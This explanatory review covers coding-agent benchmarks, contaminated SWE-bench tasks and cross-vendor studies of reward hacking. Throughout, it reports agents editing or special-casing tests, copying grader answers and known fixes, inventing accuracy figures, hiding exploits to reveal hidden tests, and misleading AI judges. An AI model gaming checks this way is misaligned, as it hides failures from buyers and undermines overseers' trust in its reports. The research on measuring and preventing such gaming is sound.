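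Still, visible tests can change what an agent builds. *Building to the Test* (2026) asked agents for a software library, which is code that other programs can use. Agents that had the tests put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. Agents without the tests built too little of the library. It is hard to tell which agents were less able and which were gaming the tests.

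Failing a held-out test is therefore weak evidence of gaming. Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added little to detection when a language model was already reading the code for gaming. Gaming may even be more common in stronger models, since Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, found it far more often in newer and more sophisticated ones. A weak model's code could easily contain more hidden defects than a strong model's but fewer deliberate tricks.

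A buyer who has to repair a defect may not care what caused it. The cause matters more for the third condition, that apparent success is cheaper to produce than correct work. In SpecBench, weaker models reached the same visible scores as stronger ones, so apparent success took less ability than correct work. If more capable models cost more to train and run, this supports the third condition, at least where the visible tests are as simple as these.

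### A smaller difference in a second benchmark

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separately checks whether weaker models hide more failures. Its 303 tasks are repairs to existing Python projects, so they are much smaller than SpecBench's. Each task has an extra requirement based on project maintainers' comments on real code. In one task, the program should report an error when it meets an unsupported type of data, and the extra requirement is that the error message must name the type. One hidden test suite checks the repair and another checks the extra requirement.

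| Model | Repairs that passed the first suite | Of those, failed the second suite when told the requirement | Failed it when not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.9% | 29.5% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.7% | 35.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.7% | 35.8% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 53.6% | 79.2% |

The first two columns of figures show runs in which the agent knew the requirement. The strongest model had the fewest hidden failures and the weakest had the most, as in SpecBench. But GPT-4o-mini passed the first suite only 28 times, and the six-point difference between GPT-5.5 and the two models in the middle could be due to chance.

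GPT-5.5's advantage over DeepSeek-V4-Flash vanishes when nobody writes the requirement down (last column). SpecBench always gives the agent a full specification, so it may overstate how much a stronger model helps a buyer whose requests are vague.

### From weak models to cheap ones

SpecBench compares gaps with models' capability, not their prices, so it does not directly show that cheap models have larger gaps. It measures capability mainly by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics. Smaller models usually cost less, so the finding probably carries over roughly to price. But a model can also be cheap because its maker runs it efficiently or accepts a thin margin, and neither makes its code worse.

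A model with a low list price isn't always cheap to run. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight models on nine sets of tasks in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*. They took each model's list price as the price of a million input tokens plus a million output tokens, which was $30 for Claude Opus 4.6, $15.75 for GPT-5.2 and $3.60 for Kimi K2.5. In 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run, mainly because it used more tokens to reason before answering.

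SpecBench's own bills show the same problem, working out at about $51 per run for Codex, $3 for Claude Code and $2 for OpenCode. Zhao and colleagues attribute the Codex bill to higher token prices, but the list price that Chen and colleagues give for GPT-5.2 is about half that of Opus 4.6. Codex may have used far more tokens, or the accounts may be incomplete, since the three bills add up to about $5,400 less than the stated total. If the figures are even roughly right, the agent that produced the lookup table cost the most per run, so the high price did not protect the buyer in that case.

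When several models pass all the visible tests on a large new program, a buyer who chooses the weakest, which is often the cheapest, will probably get more hidden failures. How many more is uncertain for current models, because the study predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

SpecBench's visible scores could not distinguish the models because nearly all of them were close to 100%. On harder benchmarks, where scores are further from the maximum, they may still track correctness. In SWE-Gate, GPT-5.5 passed the first suite most often and also had the fewest hidden failures when given the requirements, so a buyer who chose it on the first score alone would have chosen well. The buyers most at risk are those who choose by price after every model passes their own tests.

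## SWE-bench scores before and after the known fixes were removed

Scores below the maximum can also mislead, because agents sometimes copy the answers. The SWE-bench family is especially vulnerable because every task comes from a bug that a project's developers have already fixed or a feature they have already added, and their solution is often on the public web.

### How old bugs become tasks

The original SWE-bench tasks come from problem reports on GitHub for 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that two groups of tests judge each patch. The first group fails on the original code and should pass once the problem is solved. The second group passes on the original code and should still pass after the change, to check that the patch broke nothing else. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers check 1,699 tasks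 for unfair tests and unclear reports, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to SWE-bench from Scale AI, which also evaluates models for AI developers. Each task comes from two consecutive versions of a project. The agent starts from the older version, and the newer one supplies the tests and the developers' fix. Because the original descriptions were often vague, people rewrote them and added requirements and the function names that the tests rely on. The average fix changes 107 lines across four files. The public set has 731 tasks, and Scale keeps another 1,134 private, including 276 from start-ups' own code.

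A model may have seen the developers' fix in training, or it may find the fix online or in the project's version history. The history contains the fix if whoever prepared the task restored the old files but left the later commits in place.

Deng and colleagues tried to keep the fixes out of training data by choosing public projects with copyleft licences. These require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, which gives AI companies a reason to avoid the code. But a licence doesn't stop an agent from searching for the fixes while it works. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that the original setup gave the agent access to the project's full history.

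The private start-up code in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) should be free of this problem. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.1 on the public tasks (23.1% to 22.7%) but lower on the private ones (14.9% to 17.8%). The private gap is only about eight tasks, though, and both models may have done worse there simply because the code is harder.

### Two benchmarks recommended and dropped

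AI companies used SWE-bench Verified as a headline score from its release in August 2024. By February 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were the cause. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. The reviewed tasks were hard, so the rate for the whole benchmark may be much lower. The flawed tasks they found make up about 16% of the full 500.

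Most of these flaws penalised correct work. In one task for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests used a function name the developers had invented for their own fix. The name wasn't in the task description, so working solutions that used a different name failed. In another task, the developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three although the task described only one.

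OpenAI also found that models had memorised some of the answers. For certain tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the task text. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting the task did not ask for, and the model mentioned in its reasoning that Django had added this setting in a later release. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of memorisation.

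SWE-bench Pro became a headline score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 57.7%, up from 55.6% for GPT-5.2. Across the industry, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models may not explain the whole rise. Hanks notes in *SWE-bench Pro* that Scale's own leaderboard used to stop agents after 50 steps and now allows 250.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the decision. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Experienced engineers, five to each task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. In one case, the instructions called for a single space and the hidden test required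 two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

A score of 80.3% is surprising given these findings. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some had tests so weak that incomplete work passed. To pass others, the model needed a lucky guess, a good sense of the project's conventions, or knowledge of the developers' fix.

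OpenAI had a commercial reason to abandon SWE-bench Pro, since its model looked weak on one version of it. In Artificial Analysis's index, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on the Pro tasks and between 64 and 84 on the index's other benchmarks. But other people who examined Pro's tests found similar problems.

### Correct code that fails

One of these audits came from Datacurve, a start-up, in May 2026. Datacurve drew 30 Pro tasks at random and ran ten model configurations on each task three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Pro's tests accepted wrong code 8.5% of the time and rejected correct code 24% of the time. Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, whose tests had error rates of about 1% or less in the same audit. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because no human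 reviewers assigned the verdicts.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to check whether each task's tests required something the task didn't specify. They counted a task as flawed only if both models flagged it, which was the case for 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. Among tasks that earlier evidence had shown to be flawed or sound, both models flagged 89% of the flawed ones and 4% of the sound ones.

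A model then loosened the flawed Verified tests, and 61% of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests passed the looser ones. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because loosening the tests of apparently sound tasks also let 29% of failed patches pass. If all the newly passing patches are correct, each of the top 30 leaderboard entries solved 33 to 60 more tasks than its score shows. The correction varies by up to five percentage points between entries, enough to change the order of close competitors.

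Aggarwal and Hu report that SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a repaired edition of SWE-Bench Pro, collects 119 Pro tasks with publicly reported faults and revises 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. OpenAI's engineers had found more than twice as many broken tasks, so the repaired edition probably still rejects some correct code.

Overly strict tests also increase the advantage of copying, even for a model that could have written a correct fix itself. The developers' fix will pass tests that require an odd name or an extra space, while a different fix that solves the problem may fail.

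### Sealing off the answers

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* tries to measure how much such copying adds to a score. The study comes from Cursor, which sells its own coding model, Composer 2.5. An AI auditor, which was not told which attempts had passed, read the records of 731 attempts at Pro tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 Max (Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning effort). It concluded that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix rather than derived it. The model found the fix on the public web in 57% of all attempts and in the project's recorded history in 9%.

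Sometimes the agent found signs in its environment that a fix existed. In one task from another SWE-bench set, it tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 and couldn't, because the copy of the program on the test machine was newer than the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

Cursor then repeated the benchmark in a stricter setup. It removed the project's history before the agent started and blocked internet access except to sites that supply the software packages a project needs. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0% on Pro, and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

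Opus 4.8 Max solved 87.1% of the tasks and retrieved a known fix in 63% of those successes, or about 55% of all tasks. Removing the fixes lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of that 55% on its own. A buyer who ignored every retrieved success would credit the model with only 32% of the tasks, which is far too low. Similarly, Datacurve's audit found that about a quarter of the Opus 4.6 successes it reviewed had copied the fix, yet that model's score barely fell in Cursor's strict setup.

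Composer 2.5 lost more than a quarter of its original score. Jain acknowledges that this was the study's largest drop on Pro and gives it as one reason not to rely on Composer's standard Pro score.

### Composer 2.5 against GPT-5.4

Cursor ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes as a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. Some of the results are below, with each model's reasoning effort in brackets.

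| Model | Standard setup | Strict setup | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5 is 0.15 points ahead of GPT-5.4 in the standard setup but 3.6 points behind it in the strict one. Among the 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort that Jain lists, Composer falls from ninth place to last. Opus 4.8 stays first, but its improvement over Opus 4.6 shrinks from 14.8 points to 6.0.

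List prices make Composer look even better in the standard setup. Cursor's *Composer* lists $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* lists $2.50 and $15. If a task takes a million input tokens and 20,000 output tokens with either model, ignoring the discount for repeated text, Composer costs $0.55 per task and GPT-5.4 costs $2.80. A buyer relying on the standard scores would see two equally good models, one at a fifth of the price, and would have no reason to consider GPT-5.4.

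With the strict scores, GPT-5.4 costs $225 more than the cheaper model over 100 tasks and solves 3.6 more of them, or about $62 for each additional solved task. That is worth paying if a failed task takes up an hour or two of a developer's time, but not if the work is trivial. In the standard setup, the buyer wrongly thinks that choosing the cheaper model saves money without losing any solved tasks.

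Composer's price advantage may be larger in practice than in this example. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) measured $0.07 per task in its own tests, against $4.82 for GPT-5.5 at its xhigh setting. But Cursor's default is a faster version of Composer, at six times the standard version's price per token. Its list prices of $3 and $15 are no lower than GPT-5.4's, and a task in the example would cost $3.30. On those assumptions, GPT-5.4 would be better on both price and quality under the strict scores for a buyer who kept the default.

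The 0.15-point lead is less than half a task, which is too small to be meaningful. The 3.6-point deficit is about 11 tasks. With 300 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so another set of tasks could produce a different order. The 20.7-point drop on Pro is about 150 tasks, so it is much harder to attribute to chance.

In December 2026, Cursor's sales page still listed Composer 2.5 at 79.8% on Multilingual, next to GPT-5.5 at 77.8%, a score OpenAI had reported. In Cursor's strict setup, GPT-5.5 at xhigh scored 74.40%, ahead of Composer. A buyer who read the sales page but not the research post would rank the two models in the wrong order.

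Copied fixes may also have raised scores in an independent ranking. When Artificial Analysis tested Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it placed third in the coding index with 62 points, 14 more than its predecessor. Almost all the gain came from the index's Pro tasks, where the score rose from 12% to 47%. The other two parts rose by only two and three points. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE because some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories. Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. DeepSWE has different tasks as well as fewer opportunities to copy, so we can't tell how much of this change was due to copying. Cursor's rerun also doesn't show how many of Composer's 35 extra points on Pro came from retrieved fixes.

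### How far to trust the rerun

Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested, which is a reason for suspicion, but the results were bad for its own model, which makes deliberate bias in the scores less likely. Cursor still stands to gain from discrediting public benchmarks. Jain recommends tests built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. On the harder CursorBench tasks, Composer 2.5 comes within two points of the best results listed for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, though outsiders can't easily check that result.

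Cursor also used outdated copies of the test environments, made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later code history. Models in newer runs should have access to fewer fixes, but the change doesn't block the public web, which was by far the more common source in the Opus audit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup with no network access and no history after the original problem report. Databricks later hid the history of its own code when it compared models.

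The amount of copying also depends on the instructions. Jain found that agents attempted it more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. The 63% figure for Opus 4.8 could therefore be higher or lower at a company that gives its agents different instructions.

A lower score in the strict setup doesn't prove that an agent had copied anything, because blocking the internet also removes documentation and discussions that a developer would normally consult. Jain treats the drop only as a proxy for the effect of the leaks. The strict setup also doesn't remove fixes that a model memorised in training, so even the strict scores may overstate how well the model would do on new problems. And because Pro's tests reject some correct code, a model that switches from copying fixes to writing its own may lose points for correct work.

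The harness can also change which model scores higher. OpenAI reported 57.7% on Pro for GPT-5.4, and Anthropic reported 53.4% for Opus 4.6. When CAIS ran both models in one simple harness, with the history hidden and GitHub blocked, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex harness with the same restrictions, so much of its drop came from the change of harness rather than from hiding the fixes.

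Developers are often right to look up a known fix. When a bug in an open-source library breaks a company's website, a good developer first checks whether the library's maintainers have already fixed it. The standard score may be the better guide for such jobs, while the strict score better reflects what a company is buying when the bugs are in its own code.

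## How often models from different vendors game their tests

Besides looking up published fixes, agents game coding tests by editing them, storing the expected answers or inventing results that their programs should have calculated. Several groups of researchers have run models from different vendors under the same rules, and their results give little support to the idea that cheap models do this more often than expensive ones. If they did, buyers who chose on price would get more apparent success and less correct work. The measured rates of gaming run from zero to more than 90%, and much of that range comes from how the researchers set up the tests.

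### Jobs with an honest solution

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on four kinds of tasks: processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each kind has six steps, which an agent does either separately or in chains where later steps need the results of earlier ones. Every task has an honest solution, and the instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring.

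In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a small machine-learning model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checks submissions and worked out that the program never loads the model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures, saved an empty model file and passed. In another task, OpenAI's o3 had to pick out certain entries from a 50-megabyte log. o3 found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them.

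Thaman recorded every command the agents ran and every file they opened, then used fixed rules to flag six kinds of gaming, including tampering with the checks, skipping required steps and reading leaked answers. A manual review of 50 flagged runs found three borderline false alarms. A separate grader recalculated the answers on hidden data, so a run can count as both correct and gamed.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never gamed the standard tasks, although their true rate could be as high as 1.3% given the margin of error. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, 13.9%, followed by o3 with 11.8%. But a model that games less doesn't necessarily deliver more correct work, since o3 completed 87.9% of the work correctly, almost the same as Opus 4.5 with 88.5%. Gaming does harm when it hides a failure, as the empty model file did, and this mostly affects buyers whose own checks are weak.

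Most of the programming puzzles that Gabor and colleagues used can also be solved honestly. They compared three complete products: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a held-out test, a check for edited test files or any of five AI judges flagged an attempt, a person made the final decision.

On the 145 puzzles with fair tests, Claude Code stored answers to test cases three times and Codex did so once. Gemini CLI changed the testing script once, although its program was correct. These counts are too small to rank the vendors. The difference is larger if guesswork, such as printing 0 for every large input, counts as gaming. Claude Code guessed 30 times, Codex once and Gemini CLI never.

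Claude Code gamed or guessed more often partly because it honestly solved only 42% of the puzzles, compared with 77% for Codex, so it had more occasions to guess. But it also gamed or guessed on a larger share of the puzzles it didn't solve honestly, 39% compared with 6% for Codex. Most of Claude Code's guesses wouldn't have fooled a buyer, because 24 of the 30 failed the visible tests. Seven of its programs and one of Codex's passed the visible tests by gaming or guessing, a difference that could be due to chance.

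### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) had an AI model alter the tests for 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 programming puzzles so that the tests conflicted with the task description. For example, if a function should turn 2 into 4, the altered test might require 5. One version of the benchmark replaces the correct test with the wrong one, and the other includes both. A program that follows the description must fail, so the share of tasks an agent passes is its gaming rate, and nobody has to judge its code. The researchers told agents to stop and report a faulty test, and not to edit it.

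On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. When a wrong test replaced the right one, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the puzzles.

The models gamed the tests at similar rates but in different ways. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese open-weight model, gamed the contradictory tests, they edited the tests in more than 79% of cases. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. GPT-5 once wrote a value that counts as equal to any text, so that two incompatible tests could both pass. A reviewer can spot an edited test in the list of changed files, but has to read the program's code to find a trick like GPT-5's.

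Gabor and colleagues object that correcting a wrong test is arguably desirable, even when the instructions forbid it. NIST applies a stricter standard to evaluations and counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. That makes sense for a benchmark, because a gamed pass inflates the score whether or not the model understood the intent. For a buyer, though, an agent that repairs a faulty test is much less worrying than one that invents accuracy figures. Gaming rates of around 50% on impossible tasks are therefore a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary work.

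Nine of the puzzles that Gabor and colleagues used have tests that contain mistakes or reject some correct answers. Codex stored answers for four of the nine, Claude Code for three and Gemini CLI for two, far more often than on the puzzles with fair tests.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) covers eight settings, only three of which involve coding or a command line. In one of these three, an agent must summarise three articles, but one of the files is empty. A script checks only the number, format and length of the summaries, and the researchers count it as gaming if the agent invents the third summary without mentioning the empty file. In another setting, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. On average, xAI's Grok 4 gamed most often, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 gamed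 least.

### Two DeepSeek models of the same size

Larger models usually cost more and may also have been trained differently, so simply comparing cheap and expensive models can mislead. Thaman kept size constant by comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both were built from the same 671-billion-parameter base model, so a token should cost about the same to produce with either. V3 was then trained mainly on examples of good answers, while R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

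V3 gamed its tests 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. The difference was between 11 and 16 percentage points in each of the four kinds of work. Running costs can't explain it, but reinforcement learning could, because a model that happens to find a shortcut during training gets the same reward as one that does the work.

The comparison doesn't prove this, since the two models differ in all their training after the base model. R1-Zero may also be an extreme case, because its reinforcement learning started directly from the base model. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a smaller difference when they compared V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a model related to R1-Zero. R1 gamed its tests 56% more often than V3, so if V3's rate were 20%, R1's would be about 31%. In three other pairs of open-weight models, gaming was 32% to 170% more frequent after reinforcement learning.

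The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Many of the problems used in this kind of training are coding problems, so the models may have learned to cheat on those. Some of the increase probably comes from greater ability, because models without the extra training sometimes made too little progress to have a chance to cheat.

Thaman sees the same pattern at other vendors. GPT-4o gamed its tests 0.9% of the time, while OpenAI's four reasoning models, whose training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, did so between 6.8% and 11.8% of the time. The Claude 4.5 models show that a seller can avoid most gaming on tasks like these. Thaman says their training combined reinforcement learning with work on safety and helpfulness. Training methods therefore seem to matter a great deal, and buyers can't infer them from a price list.

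### Do cheaper models game more?

The table gives the rates for individual models. Thaman measured the rates for data work, with those for harder versions of the tasks in brackets. The puzzle rates come from Gabor and colleagues and exclude guesswork. Zhong and colleagues measured the rates for SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests.

| Vendor | Model | Data work (harder versions) | Puzzles with fair tests | Contradictory tests |
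|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.9% (4.1%) | – | – |
| OpenAI | o1 | 6.8% (12.4%) | – | – |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 7.1% (13.8%) | – | – |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 8.4% (15.2%) | – | – |
| OpenAI | o3 | 11.8% (19.6%) | – | 49% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | – | 0.7% | 54% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% (3.4%) | – | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% (8.2%) | – | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 2.1% | – |
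| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | – | – | 50% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% (1.8%) | – | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% (1.2%) | – | – |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% (3.6%) | – | – |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% (9.7%) | 0.7% | – |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% (3.9%) | – | – |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% (22.3%) | – | – |

None of these studies compares gaming with list prices, but we can make a rough comparison between each vendor's larger model and its smaller one, which usually costs less. On the standard data work, Gemini 2.5 Flash gamed less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.8% versus 4.6%), and o4-mini gamed less often than o3 (8.4% versus 11.8%). Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both had gaming rates of zero. Only the gap between the Gemini models looks too large to be chance, and it goes against the idea that cheaper models game more.

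In SpecBench, weaker models had more hidden failures, and few of these came from deliberate tricks. A buyer who picks a smaller model may well get more defects, but probably not because the model games its tests more.

Paying for more reasoning doesn't seem to reduce gaming either. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models at low and high reasoning effort. High effort uses more tokens, so it usually costs more. All six models gamed more at high effort, although the margins of error overlapped for three of them.

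The data are too thin for a meaningful correlation between price and gaming, even with a list price for every model. The 13 models come from only four vendors, and models from the same company share much of their training, so they can't be treated as independent cases. OpenAI's four reasoning models would have a large influence on any trend. Ability is almost unrelated to gaming in this group, with a rank correlation of about 0.06 between the share of work a model completed correctly and its gaming rate.

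The ranking of vendors changes from study to study. Anthropic's models had the lowest rates in two of the four studies, but Claude Opus 4.1 was level with OpenAI's models on the contradictory tests, and Claude Code had the highest rate on the puzzles, by a wide margin if guesswork counts as gaming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ranking varies even more. It was among the least likely to game in the eight mixed settings, but Gabor and colleagues call it a clear outlier for gaming on puzzles with fair tests. In Cursor's reruns without the known fixes, Opus 4.8 lost more points than GPT-5.4.

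### Newer models

On some benchmarks, Anthropic's newer models game less than its older ones. Thaman found a gaming rate of 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and zero for the two 4.5 models. Gabor and colleagues also found a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models, with no gaming by Sonnet 4.5. Zhong and colleagues found less gaming by Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 than by 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's models don't show the same improvement, and Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time across all vendors.

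Some of Anthropic's improvement may be confined to easy work. The harder versions of Thaman's tasks have more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, but the same opportunities to cheat. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models gamed more on these versions, including Sonnet 4.5 (1.8%) and Opus 4.5 (1.2%), though neither model's increase is statistically significant on its own. Gabor and colleagues have a similar concern about their own results. Better models solve more of a fixed set of puzzles honestly, so the gaming may have moved to harder tasks.

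Difficulty had the opposite effect in the study by Zhong and colleagues, where agents gamed the impossible versions of easy tasks more often than those of hard tasks. A likely reason is that an agent has to understand the code before it can find a way to cheat. In Thaman's tasks, a harder job made the honest route longer but not the shortcut.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that newer models still game demanding tasks. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator, assessed the risks from AI agents used inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. Its predecessor,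 Opus 4.5, is one of the two models that scored zero on Thaman's standard tasks. More broadly, according to an automated summary of the METR report, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

OpenAI's newer models have similar problems. Rogero reports that in June 2026, METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same software tasks and harness. In one case, Sol concealed exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

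The figures for Opus 4.6 and Sol come from different tasks, so they can't show which model games its tests more often. Rogero also finds mixed results on whether more capable models do this more often. None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why the same model can score 1% or 92%

The wording of the instructions can greatly change how often a model games its tests. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 gamed 92% of the tasks under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, which told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The same change lowered o3's rate from more than 85% to 33%. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

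Asking a model not to cheat may not reduce gaming. Rogero reproduces the results of a 2025 METR test in which the gaming rate was 80% with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% after METR added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

Letting agents stop and ask for help can reduce gaming more than forbidding it does. Zhong and colleagues gave agents a phrase they could submit to end the task and request human help. GPT-5's gaming on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. GPT-5 gamed the tests slightly more often than Opus 4.1 without this option and much less often with it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a similar split. Permission to skip or abandon impossible tasks sharply reduced gaming by OpenAI's and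 xAI's models, but had no effect on the other models or slightly increased their gaming. A ranking of vendors can therefore depend on whether the harness lets agents give up on a task.

The measured rate also depends on how researchers look for gaming. AI judges made few mistakes on the short programs that Gabor and colleagues gave them. The two Claude models that Zhong and colleagues tried as judges caught 86–89% of the gamed puzzles but only 42–65% of the gamed SWE-bench tasks. In one SWE-bench task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop Django from using outdated names for its database settings, but the altered test required an old name. The model wrote code that passed the test, and the judge accepted the model's explanation that this kept the program compatible with older versions.

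Fixed rules are more consistent but catch only the tricks that somebody anticipated, so Thaman treats the published rates as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead builds specific opportunities for gaming into a task, so that a program can tell with certainty whether the agent used them. This makes comparisons between models more reliable, though an agent might still find a shortcut that the designers hadn't planned.

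Companies that use coding agents can reduce gaming themselves by changing the test setup. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful gaming nearly disappeared, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting the agents read the tests but not edit them restored their performance and stopped them from altering the tests, but they could still write special cases to pass them. Thaman combined four protections: varying the intermediate files, verifying each step, making the grader inaccessible to the agent and restricting which files the agent could open. Together they cut the average gaming rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of work completed correctly barely changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). A company whose cheap model games its tests may therefore gain more by protecting the tests than by paying for another vendor's model, although these protections won't prevent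 ordinary coding errors.

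## What people find when they inspect code that passed

Someone reading the code can still find ordinary errors that no test catches. In a few studies, experienced people rejected much of the model-written work they judged, even though it had passed the tests or scored well on benchmarks.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

Developers usually submit a change to a shared project as a pull request, which others can read and discuss before anyone merges it into the main code. In open-source projects, the maintainers decide what to merge. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares maintainers' decisions with SWE-bench test results.

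METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual, and nobody told them which patches came from an AI. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR asked them not to penalise patches for lacking new tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one.

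The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although their projects had originally merged all 47. Some of these rejections were a matter of taste, since the maintainers rated the average human fix as about 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR adjusted for these rejections by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

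The adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, and that maintainers would have merged its patches for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Without the adjustment, they would have merged about two in five of the passing AI patches, compared with two in three of the human ones.

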